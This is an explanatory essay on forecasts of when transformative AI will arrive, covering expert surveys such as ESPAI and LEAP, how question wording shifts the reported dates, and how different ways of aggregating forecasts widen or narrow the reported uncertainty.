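# Should expert disagreement widen the reported uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive?

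## What timeline forecasts say and where their spread appears

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Estimates of when it will arrive are called AI timelines. Researchers have surveyed AI experts on this question since at least 2009, and forecasting tournaments, prediction websites and a few small groups of forecasters have since added their own estimates. Most of this work is reported to the public as a single year, but the people behind each published year disagree with one another, often by decades, and are individually unsure as well.

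### Reading a forecast as a curve

A careful forecast of a date is a cumulative curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve starts low, never falls, and levels off at the probability that the event ever happens.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert, meaning the middle one when all the answers are ranked, gives a 25% chance that AGI exists by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. These years are the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of the forecast, and the 50% quantile is also called the median. The interquartile range runs from the 25% to the 75% quantile,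 here 26 years, and holds the middle half of the probability. The forecast leaves a 25% chance that AGI arrives before 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065, and a report that gives only "2050" omits this uncertainty.

The LEAP curve is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert thinks that is 80% likely, so the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

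Readers often confuse the median with the mode, the single most likely year, which is where the curve climbs fastest. The LEAP curve gains about 2.3 percentage points a year between 2039 and 2050 and about 1.7 a year between 2050 and 2065, so its mode probably falls before its median. This is usual for AI timelines, because arrival could come much later than expected but cannot come in the past. Comparing a mode with a median can therefore suggest a shift of years in a forecast that has not changed. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and they later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The Guardian, the Washington Post and others compared that most likely year with newer figures based on medians. The AI Futures Project called the comparison wrong in *Clarifying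 how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

### The events behind the dates

Surveys ask about stand-ins for transformative AI because two respondents could expect the same future and disagree about whether it was "comparable to the industrial revolution." *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, used two. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both concern feasibility, not adoption. The two events seem nearly the same, yet the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues do not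 know why, but suspect the gap is at least partly a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the form of a question rather than its content.

Neither stand-in matches transformative AI exactly. Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential model of AI timelines in 2020, pointed out that HLMI is the more demanding condition, because machines that only complement human workers could transform the world without replacing anyone. Under other definitions, transformative AI is harder to reach. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that followed a 2022 tournament and defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its highest earlier level. The superforecasters in that survey (people with unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and transformative AI 3.8%. The experts gave 25% and 16%. For the superforecasters,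 changing only the event being forecast changed the probability by a factor of more than three.

### Who makes the forecasts

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the largest source. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals, of whom 1,714 answered the HLMI question and 774 the FAOL question. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these people know AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting. Most respondents are also new in each round. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, 17% of those invited in 2022 replied, and only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents had also answered in 2016. Comparing those two rounds therefore doesn't track how individuals changed their minds, because the samples are mostly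 different people.

LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does follow individuals. Since the summer of 2025 it has surveyed the same panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, along with members of the public. Of the experts and superforecasters who took part in the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, 264 had also completed the first.

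The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months of 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts estimated when an "advanced AI" would appear that could, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. Nine of those experts worked on AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that the "expert" group also included specialists in fields such as nuclear and biological risk. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. None of them updated their forecasts after 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

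Forecasting websites let anyone with an account contribute. The best known is Metaculus, where about 1,800 people have forecast the arrival of a "weakly general" AI system. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that these volunteers may be unusually keen on AI. It also argues that the site's main AGI question is too strict because it requires robotic skills, and too loose because it ignores whether a system can carry out long projects.

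Some forecasts come from small groups whose members build models or pool their judgment. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters, gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, now publishes revised forecasts several times a year. These groups examine the evidence in more detail than a survey respondent can in a few minutes, but their members chose the work because they already thought AI was important, which may bias their forecasts. 80,000 Hours finds some weakness in every group it reviews, and concludes that expert opinion neither shows that AGI will arrive soon nor rules it out.

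### Headline dates in 2026

The most abrupt revision of 2026 came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the AI Futures Project, that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They put the chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%. Less than three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had described their timelines as little changed. They changed their forecast chiefly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making progress about twice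 as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI.

The press quickly picked up the new dates. The headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which gives the early end of a forecast's range but not its middle. Defense One, the defence news site that ran the story, summarised it as AI speeding up research and potentially creating a runaway loop, without giving a probability.

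| Forecasters | When they forecast | Event | Headline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 50% by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 50% by 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | 50% by November 2030 | Metaculus |
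| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First weakly general AI system | 50% by September 2027 | Metaculus |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |

The dates in the headline column differ by more than twenty years, but some of that gap reflects when the forecasts were made rather than disagreement among experts. The LEAP panel answered before METR published its report, and forecasts have been changing quickly. 80,000 Hours recorded a Metaculus median of 2033 for AGI in February 2026, and by July Metaculus's date for general AI was late 2030.

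More of the spread comes from forecasters dating different events. A week after the AI Futures update, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that "different people are talking about different things". A timeline may refer to the automation of AI research, to AI that outdoes people at everything, to some visible effect in the physical world, or to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Two forecasters can agree about one of these and be far apart on another. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research but denies that it is evidence about the next step, from there to AI that beats experts in every field. People with long timelines tend to think this step will be slow because AI developers will have to collect data in domains far from their own. If they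 are right, the AI Futures Project could be correct about an automated AI researcher in 2027, and LEAP's 2050 could still be a reasonable date for AGI.

The ranges printed beside these dates follow different conventions. Metaculus gives its weakly general date as September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029). That range runs from the 25% to the 75% quantile, as shown by an early-2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which lists the quartiles separately. For the 2022 tournament, Hadshar gives the superforecasters' date as 2060 (2035–2120), but this range runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile. The tournament's range therefore looks wider next to Metaculus' than it would if both used the same quantiles.

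### One person's doubt and the distance between people

Each of these ranges could describe either within-expert uncertainty, which is how wide each expert's own curve is, or between-expert disagreement, which is how far apart the middles of the curves are.

Even close colleagues at the AI Futures Project disagree about when AGI will arrive. According to the group's *Clarifying* post, Daniel Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2028 in February 2025. Two months later, a colleague's entry was 2031. The team's own model had produced 2027 and 2028 for an earlier milestone, a superhuman coder, but that colleague settled on 2030 for it, partly in case the model was missing something. Forecasts differ far more in ESPAI, a survey of thousands. 80,000 Hours notes that some respondents expected HLMI within a few years and others in hundreds of years.

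Grace and colleagues plot a random sample of individual curves beside the average one. The band around the average shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of published AI researchers. It was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because almost four times as many people took part, and Grace and colleagues warn that the narrowing does not mean the respondents' predictions had converged. With enough respondents, the band would shrink almost to a line, however much they disagreed and however unsure each of them was.

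In an invented example, three experts all hold the LEAP curve, with a median of 2050 and an interquartile range of 2039 to 2065. They agree, but each is uncertain. Three other experts are each confident but disagree, with medians of 2030, 2050 and 2070 and interquartile ranges that extend only one year either side. The middle expert's median is 2050 in both panels, so a report that gives only that year would not show the difference between them.

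Anyone who publishes a timeline range has to decide whether to add the disagreement between experts to each expert's own uncertainty. For the confident panel, reporting the typical expert's own range gives 2049 to 2051, which would strike most readers as absurd because two of the three experts reject it. Averaging the three experts' curves into one, known as pooling, gives 2031 to 2069. For the panel that agrees, both methods give 2039 to 2065. Pooling widens the confident panel's range from two years to 38 entirely because its experts disagree.

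The case for adding expert disagreement to the reported uncertainty is strongest if the three confident experts have the same event in mind and read the evidence differently, since a policymaker then has little basis for picking one of them. The case is much weaker if the expert who answered 2030 was thinking of machines that can do every task and the one who answered 2070 was thinking of machines that can do every job, because part of the forty-year gap would then come from the questionnaire's wording.

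## How the wording of the question changes the answers

To find out how much the form of a question matters, Grace and colleagues wrote two versions of every timing question in ESPAI and randomly assigned each respondent to one form for the whole survey. Half got the fixed-years form, which asks how likely a milestone is by each of a few dates (for HLMI, 10, 20 and 40 years ahead). The other half got the fixed-probabilities form, which asks how many years will pass before the milestone becomes 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

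Both forms ask for three points on the same cumulative probability curve. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should write "50%" beside the 20-year date on the fixed-years form and "20 years" beside 50% on the fixed-probabilities form. If respondents had such curves in mind, the two groups would have given nearly the same average answer, because each had about 850 people assigned at random.

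### Years or probabilities

The two halves of the sample gave very different dates in 2023. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities form, the combined curve for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. Among those given the fixed-years form, it took 34 years, until 2057. The headline date of 2047 comes from averaging everyone's curves. The fixed-years form also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the gap isn't a quirk of one sample.

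That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year fall in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The fall is still real, because Grace and colleagues used both forms in both surveys. They also tested it among the fixed-probabilities respondents alone and found that, if opinion had not moved, a difference of that size would turn up by chance about once in ten thousand samples. But comparing one team's fixed-years survey with another team's fixed-probabilities survey could show a 17-year shift in timelines when nobody has changed their mind.

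The 17 and the 34 depend on the smooth curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to each respondent's three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the numbers respondents typed. The table gives some of them. In each row, 70% of the answers lie between the outer columns.

| What the respondent filled in | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
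|---|---|---|---|
| Years until HLMI is 50% likely | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Years until FAOL is 50% likely | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

Respondents gave earlier dates for HLMI when asked for the year it would reach a given probability (the fixed-probabilities form) than when asked for its probability by a given year (the fixed-years form). The median answer on the fixed-probabilities form put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. On the fixed-years form, the median probability was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The median date for a 10% chance was 5 years away on the fixed-probabilities form and 10 years away on the fixed-years form.

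The pattern also holds for single occupations. For the job of retail salesperson, people asked for the probability by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among people asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

Neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski explains why the fixed-years form gives later dates. One plausible reason is that the fixed-probabilities form assumes the milestone will at some point be 90% likely, so respondents can only say when, whereas a sceptic can answer 0% for all three dates on the fixed-years form. The median answers are also suspiciously round (5, 20 and 50 years; 10%, 30% and 50%), which suggests quick guessing more than reading values off a curve that respondents already had in mind. If so, respondents formed many of these forecasts when they read the question, and its wording helped to shape them.

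A test on the public, run alongside the 2022 forecasting tournament, found a much larger effect. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that members of the public first put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 2%. When the researchers asked for the same risk as "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the answer fell to 1 in 30 million. The format and the examples changed together, so we can't tell which mattered more, and at the time of the interview the institute had not tried the test on experts. Karger adds that when the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest number still on the list. Timeline questions mostly involve middling probabilities, which leave less room for such large shifts, but ESPAI's doubling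 shows that wording can still change the answers.

### Every task or every job

The gap between ESPAI's two target events is wider still, with the 2023 round giving 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, the question about jobs. The dates were 2061 and 2136 in 2016, and 2060 and 2164 in 2022. FAOL has come out more than sixty years later than HLMI in every round. Its date has also been much less stable, moving 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, while the HLMI date moved 1 year earlier and then another 13.

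This gap is hard to read as a considered belief about the world. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. If so, FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. But in Adamczewski's summary of the published curves, HLMI reaches 50% by 2047, while FAOL is only 20% likely by 2051. No respondent had to contradict themselves, because each saw only one of the two questions. The contradiction appears only between the answers of two random groups from the same population.

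Grace and colleagues name two differences between the questions that might account for the gap. One is that only the HLMI question had a preamble telling respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so people who answered the FAOL question could allow for wars, pandemics and collapses. This could explain part of the gap but probably not much of it. To lower a chance of at least 50% by 2051 to 20%, respondents would have had to expect a disruption that blocked automation in 60% of the futures where it would otherwise have happened. Few researchers are likely to be that pessimistic about the next three decades, and few are likely to have read the questionnaire so closely that a missing sentence changed their answer.

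The preceding questions are a better candidate explanation. People who answered the FAOL question had first dated the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Grace and colleagues then asked them to think of an existing job that would be among the last to become automatable, and to date that too. Only then did they date full automation of labor, which by definition cannot come before the hardest of these jobs is automatable. HLMI respondents had instead dated a handful of specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a pop song. The sample as a whole gave all but six of the survey's 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. The FAOL group may well have reasoned from the hardest case, and the HLMI group from fairly easy ones. The tasks varied from person to person, so the existing data could show whether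 people who were assigned harder ones gave later HLMI dates.

If the order of the questions is the main cause, the FAOL answers are arguably the better ones, since those respondents had at least thought about surgeons. But the FAOL date has jumped about from round to round, and a third estimate is much closer to the HLMI forecast. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it, and extended that rate of progress forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for the direct HLMI forecast and 93 years for FAOL. However, the 19 years refer to one research area at a time, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the typical one.

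Respondents may also have understood the two questions as describing different events, regardless of the definitions. A "task" suggests something short and well specified, while a job includes physical work, vague responsibilities and unexpected problems, so a machine that could do any well-specified task might still be unable to do a job. "Full automation of labor" also sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and some respondents may have estimated when that would happen, despite the instruction to consider feasibility and not adoption. If respondents did have different events in mind, part of the 69-year gap is a forecast of the time between them.

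### Whether to merge the two questions

Adamczewski argues that ESPAI's users should get one curve that covers both questions. The definitions are nearly the same, so the questions can be treated as two framings of one question, and averaging over framings is a normal way to reduce the influence of any one of them. Publishing two dates 69 years apart also lets readers choose the one that suits them, and in practice nearly all of them choose HLMI. Adamczewski therefore pooled the answers to both questions before combining them, drawing repeatedly from the smaller FAOL group so that each question had equal weight. The merged curve gives automation of "all tasks or occupations" a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 2047 and 2116 dates came from a different method of combining answers, so 2073 is not strictly comparable with them.

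There is also a good argument from consistency against never combining answers to different wordings in one curve. Grace and colleagues report the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities dates for HLMI separately to show the framing effect, but they merge the two sets of answers in their curves and headline dates, even though the separate dates differ by a factor of two. Anyone who rejects all such merging would have to split these answers too, which would leave ESPAI with four curves, two each for HLMI and FAOL, and no headline date.

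But the two kinds of merging are not quite alike. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions describe the same event in the same words, so the average of their answers is a rough estimate of when that event will happen. Nobody knows whether respondents think of HLMI and FAOL as the same event. If they do, 2073 is a reasonable compromise, but if they don't, it is not an estimate of when either event will happen.

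Weighting the two questions equally is also a choice. If every answer counted once, HLMI would supply 69% of them and the merged date would be earlier. The FAOL curve also involves a good deal of guesswork about the far future. Its fixed-years respondents gave no probability for any date more than 50 years ahead, and their median probability for that date was 10%, so the 50% point for this group comes entirely from the fitted curve. Every fitted curve eventually rises to 100%, even where the respondent may have thought that some jobs would never be automated. Adamczewski also found that FAOL opinion for 2080 and 2100 splits into a large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so a median that falls between them reflects few respondents' views.

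Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement, and advises against reducing the survey to a single 50% year in any case. That seems right, and it weakens the argument for merging, which was that readers need one number. A report could instead state that researchers expect machines to be able to do every task by 2047 and every job by 2116, and that nobody has explained the gap. That is short enough to quote, and it would give policymakers a more accurate, though less convenient, picture than 2073 does.

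### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

The wording of a question in the first LEAP surveys, in 2025, caused a different kind of problem. The Forecasting Research Institute described three versions of the world at the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" version, AI is a capable assistant. In the "rapid progress" version, it writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. A "moderate progress" version lies between them. The institute asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each version as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each version was.

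In November 2025 the institute published the average answers as probabilities, saying the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Critics soon pointed out that the answers were predicted shares of votes, not probabilities. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

An invented example shows how far a person's prediction of the panel's vote can be from their own view. Suppose Ana thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. She expects 80% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it comes, and 10% to call progress rapid even if it is not. She therefore predicts that 24% of the panel will vote for rapid progress (20% of 80% plus 80% of 10%). Ben is certain that progress will be moderate, but he gives the same answer because he expects 24% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

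Ana's answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is 24%, the probability-weighted average of the shares she considers possible. Under absolute error, it would be 10%, the share in the more likely case. Probably few panelists did this arithmetic partway through a long survey, after more than three pages of scenario text. At least one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that they had answered a different question from the one on the page, and the institute's footnote had described the question wrongly.

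Asking panelists to forecast the panel's vote can also make them seem to disagree less than they do. Suppose that two panelists share Ana's expectations about how the panel would vote, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other a 60% chance. Their vote forecasts are 13.5% and 52%, so a 55-point disagreement appears as 38.5 points. The more fallible panelists think the panel is, the closer together their forecasts are. This wording probably hid some of the disagreement, whereas differences of wording in ESPAI add to the apparent spread of opinion.

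The institute asked about the panel's vote because people will still be arguing in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so a direct forecast could never be scored, whereas the vote will be on record. One of its researchers also argued that the question separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from that panelist's view of the group. These are sensible aims for a tournament meant to reward accuracy, but they don't make the answers probabilities of the scenarios. By 2 December 2025 the institute had accepted this and changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The question was one of 18 in that report, and the panel's AGI dates come from a separate report.

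The scenarios had another problem, which the correction did not fix. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, so respondents who expected less had no scenario that fit their view. The institute agreed to stress that panelists were choosing the "best matching" scenario, but one of its researchers also mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Averaging the answers would not reveal that respondents disagreed about whether this scenario was a bold prediction or a description of the present.

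### Telling wording apart from people

When two published dates differ, the forecasters, the month, the event and the form of the question usually differ too, so there's no way to tell how much each contributed. ESPAI randomly assigns respondents to different wordings, so people who expect AI soon are equally likely to land in either group, as are pessimists, careless readers and people from any particular university. A consistent difference between the groups must therefore come from the wording, and the spread of answers within one group must come from something else.

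Answers to the same question in the same form varied more than the median did when the wording changed. When respondents were asked how many years until HLMI is 50% likely, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years, a factor of seven, while switching to the fixed-years form moves the median by a factor of two. For FAOL, the middle 70% ranged from 20 to 200 years, a factor of ten, while the median for jobs and the median for tasks differ by a factor of three and a half.

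Wording affects the answers, but a rough calculation suggests that most of the disagreement in ESPAI is between people who read the same wording. The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities accounts for about an eighth of the variation in HLMI dates. The choice between tasks and jobs accounts for about a quarter of the variation when the two questions have equal weight. These estimates assume that the logarithm of the years is normally distributed. They compare the variance within each group, estimated from the percentiles in the table, with the variance that comes from the gap between the groups' medians.

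Some of that remaining spread is consistent enough to look like real disagreement. In all three surveys, researchers who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. But not all of the spread can be real disagreement. Two people may read "every task" differently, as the LEAP panelists did with "slow progress", and one person may answer 20 years one day and 30 another. Random assignment measures the average effect of a wording on a group, but detecting inconsistency in individuals requires asking the same people the same question twice. So the spread within one wording is an upper limit on how much experts truly disagree about the event that the question names. Adamczewski similarly concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

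Whether to combine answers to differently worded questions depends on whether the questions describe the same event. Fixed-year and fixed-probability questions do, so combining their answers makes sense. Nobody knows which form produces better forecasts, so a somewhat wider range is reasonable. The two dates should still appear next to the combined one, because readers can see from "2040 or 2057, depending on how the question was put" that the uncertainty comes partly from the wording, which they couldn't see from a wide band around 2047.

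Widening the range is a mistake if the wordings name different events. A minister who wants to know when AI might outperform professionals at desk work is not helped by a range widened to cover the automation of surgeons, and may conclude that experts are deeply split about desk work when they have hardly been asked about it. Such forecasts belong in separate rows, each with its own range. HLMI and FAOL should probably have separate rows too, even though it's unclear whether they name different events, because readers can average two curves but can't recover them from a merged one.

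## Ways of combining many forecasts into one

Grace and colleagues built the ESPAI curve that reaches 50% in 2047 from about five thousand numbers, three from each respondent. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. Both steps involve choices that the respondents never saw. The type of curve fitted has very little effect on the headline dates, but the type of average can move them by decades and determines whether disagreement shows up in the result at all.

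### From three answers to one person's curve

On the fixed-probabilities form, the median answers for HLMI were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A respondent who gives these answers hasn't said how likely HLMI is within 12 or 35 years. Adamczewski suggests that anyone interested in one question on one form may do better to use the raw answers, because that adds no assumptions. But combining both forms into a single curve requires estimating the probabilities in between, because one form asks for probabilities at fixed years and the other for years at fixed probabilities, so the answers share no point at which to average them.

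Grace and colleagues fill the gaps with gamma distributions. These curves start at zero on the day of the survey and have a long right tail, which suits arrival dates. A gamma curve has two parameters, a shape that sets how lopsided it is and a scale that stretches it along the time axis. For the respondent above, a gamma curve through the 50% and 90% answers puts the 10% year about five and a half years away, close to the respondent's answer of five. But a curve with two parameters won't always match three points, and some respondents' answers are far from any gamma curve.

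In those cases the fitting rule decides which answer to sacrifice. The published method picks the gamma curve with the smallest sum of squared errors in probability:

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's probabilities at three dates, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the fitted curve's probabilities at the same dates. Squared error gives a ten-point miss the same weight anywhere on the scale. For example, one respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. That miss adds no more to the squared error than changing 50% to 60% would, although it raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1.

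Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the respondents examined. In the worst fits, the curve matched two answers but not the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead, which for each answer is −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)], where p is the respondent's probability and q is the fitted curve's. Turning 90% into 99.98% adds about 25 times as much loss as turning 50% into 60%.

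Adamczewski also replaced the gamma with "flexible" curves, which pass smoothly through all three of a respondent's answers. These clearly fit individuals better, yet the combined curve hardly changed. It also hardly changed under the log loss or with other textbook families such as the Weibull. Adamczewski does not fully understand why, except that most of the gamma fits were already acceptable. Much of the reason is probably that averaging dilutes errors in a minority of curves. If 15% of respondents had curves ten points too high at some date, and nobody had a curve that was too low, the average would be only 1.5 points too high.

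Curve fitting matters more in the tails than in the middle. LEAP asks each person for their 25%, 50% and 75% years, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a working paper on the panel's methods, describes fitting a gamma curve to them by minimising the errors in years. (For quantities with both a floor and a ceiling, such as percentages, the panel uses a beta curve.) Half of each person's probability lies outside the range between their 25% and 75% years. The gamma curve determines how that half is spread, and the working paper warns that its results may be less reliable there. An estimate of the chance of AGI within two or three years taken from such a curve therefore mostly reflects an assumption about the shape of the tail.

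### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Suppose five forecasts are plotted as curves on one chart, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. A vertical method combines the five probabilities for a given year, while a horizontal method combines the five years in which the curves reach a given probability. The two methods generally give different answers.

An invented panel of five forecasters illustrates the differences. Each forecaster has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for the year of arrival. The distributions are centred on 2029, 2033, 2040, 2055 and 2080, with standard deviations of 2, 4, 8, 15 and 25 years respectively. About two-thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its centre, so the forecasters who expect AI soonest are also the most confident.

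Write Fᵢ(t) for the probability that forecaster i gives to arrival by year t, and Qᵢ(p) for the year by which forecaster i gives probability p. With n forecasters, the simplest summary is the median of medians:

median of Q₁(50%), Q₂(50%), …, Qₙ(50%)

This method produces a single year with no range, which for the panel is 2040. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a public survey, reports its results the same way and gives 2030 for a version of HLMI limited to cognitive tasks. A report can add the interquartile range of the medians, 2033 to 2055 for the panel, but that range measures only disagreement between experts.

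The median of quantiles repeats the calculation at every probability:

Q(p) = median of Q₁(p), Q₂(p), …, Qₙ(p)

The five forecasters' 25% years are about 2028, 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2063, so the combined 25% year is the median, 2035. The combined 75% year is 2045. LEAP's years for AGI (2039, 2050 and 2065) also appear to be medians of this kind, since the Forecasting Research Institute attributes them to the median expert.

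In the invented panel, all of these quantiles come from the forecaster centred on 2040, because the five curves never cross from 2026 onward. If the other four moved their centres to 2040 and kept their standard deviations, the combined range would still be 2035 to 2045. The method therefore gives the same range for a panel whose central dates span 51 years as for one that agrees completely on the central date. In a real survey, different people occupy the middle at different dates, so the "median expert" is a composite, but the distance of the other forecasts from the middle still has no effect on the result.

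Taking the median generally gives the same result whether forecasts are combined vertically or horizontally. The median of the five probabilities for 2030 is 11%, and the horizontally combined curve also gives 11% for 2030. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had no proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora et al., 2013) had already shown that it holds under certain conditions. The two results can differ slightly when the number of forecasters is even, for example, because the median is then usually taken as the average of the middle two values. If the 2080 forecaster dropped out, the combined 50% year would be 2035 vertically and between 2036 and 2037 horizontally. In a survey of a thousand people, the middle two answers are nearly identical, so the difference is negligible.

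Means do depend on the direction. The quantile average works horizontally:

Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n

When all the curves are normal, their quantile average is also normal, and its centre and standard deviation are the averages of the individual centres and standard deviations (Taylor and Meng, 2023, *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*). The panel's quantile average is therefore a normal curve centred on 2047 with a standard deviation of 10.8 years and an interquartile range of 2040 to 2055. Disagreement shifts the centre of this curve but does not widen it.

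The pooled distribution, or linear pool, works vertically:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The pooled distribution gives the probability of getting each year if one picks one of the five forecasters at random and then draws a year from that forecaster's curve. Its interquartile range is about 2031 to 2058, or 27 years, compared with 11 years for the median of quantiles. If all five forecasters were centred on 2040, the pooled range would shrink to about 2036 to 2044, so most of its width comes from their disagreement.

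The published ESPAI curves are linear pools that count every respondent equally. A linear pool can also weight forecasters unequally, as long as the weights sum to one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes weights that give computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals a quarter of the total each. Policy professionals made up 34% of the expert respondents and industry staff 20%, so this adjustment alone makes an industry respondent count about 1.7 times as much as a policy respondent.

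| Method | 25% year | 50% year | 75% year | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of quantiles | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | 11% | 99% |
| Quantile average | 2040 | 2047 | 2055 | 5% | 88% |
| Pooled distribution | 2031 | 2038 | 2058 | 22% | 77% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2032 | 2035 | 2037 | 13% | Over 99% |

The table shows all the panel's results, including those for the geometric mean of odds, which needs its own section. The chance of arrival by 2030 ranges from 5% to 22% across the rows, although all of them use the same five forecasts. The pool gives 22% because the 2029 forecaster's 69% pulls the average up. The median gives 11% because it doesn't depend on how far above the middle that forecaster is. For arrival by 2060, the pool is lower than the median, at 77% compared with 99%, because the 2080 forecaster's doubts pull the average down.

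These methods also react differently to one extreme opinion. If the 2080 forecaster changes to 2180, the median of quantiles does not move. The quantile average moves 20 years later, to 2060–2075, and gets no wider. The pool's 25% year stays at 2031 and its 75% year moves from 2058 to 2065, but its 90% year jumps from 2082 to 2180. A pool mostly confines an outlier's effect to one end of the range, where readers can easily see it if the report includes quantiles that far out.

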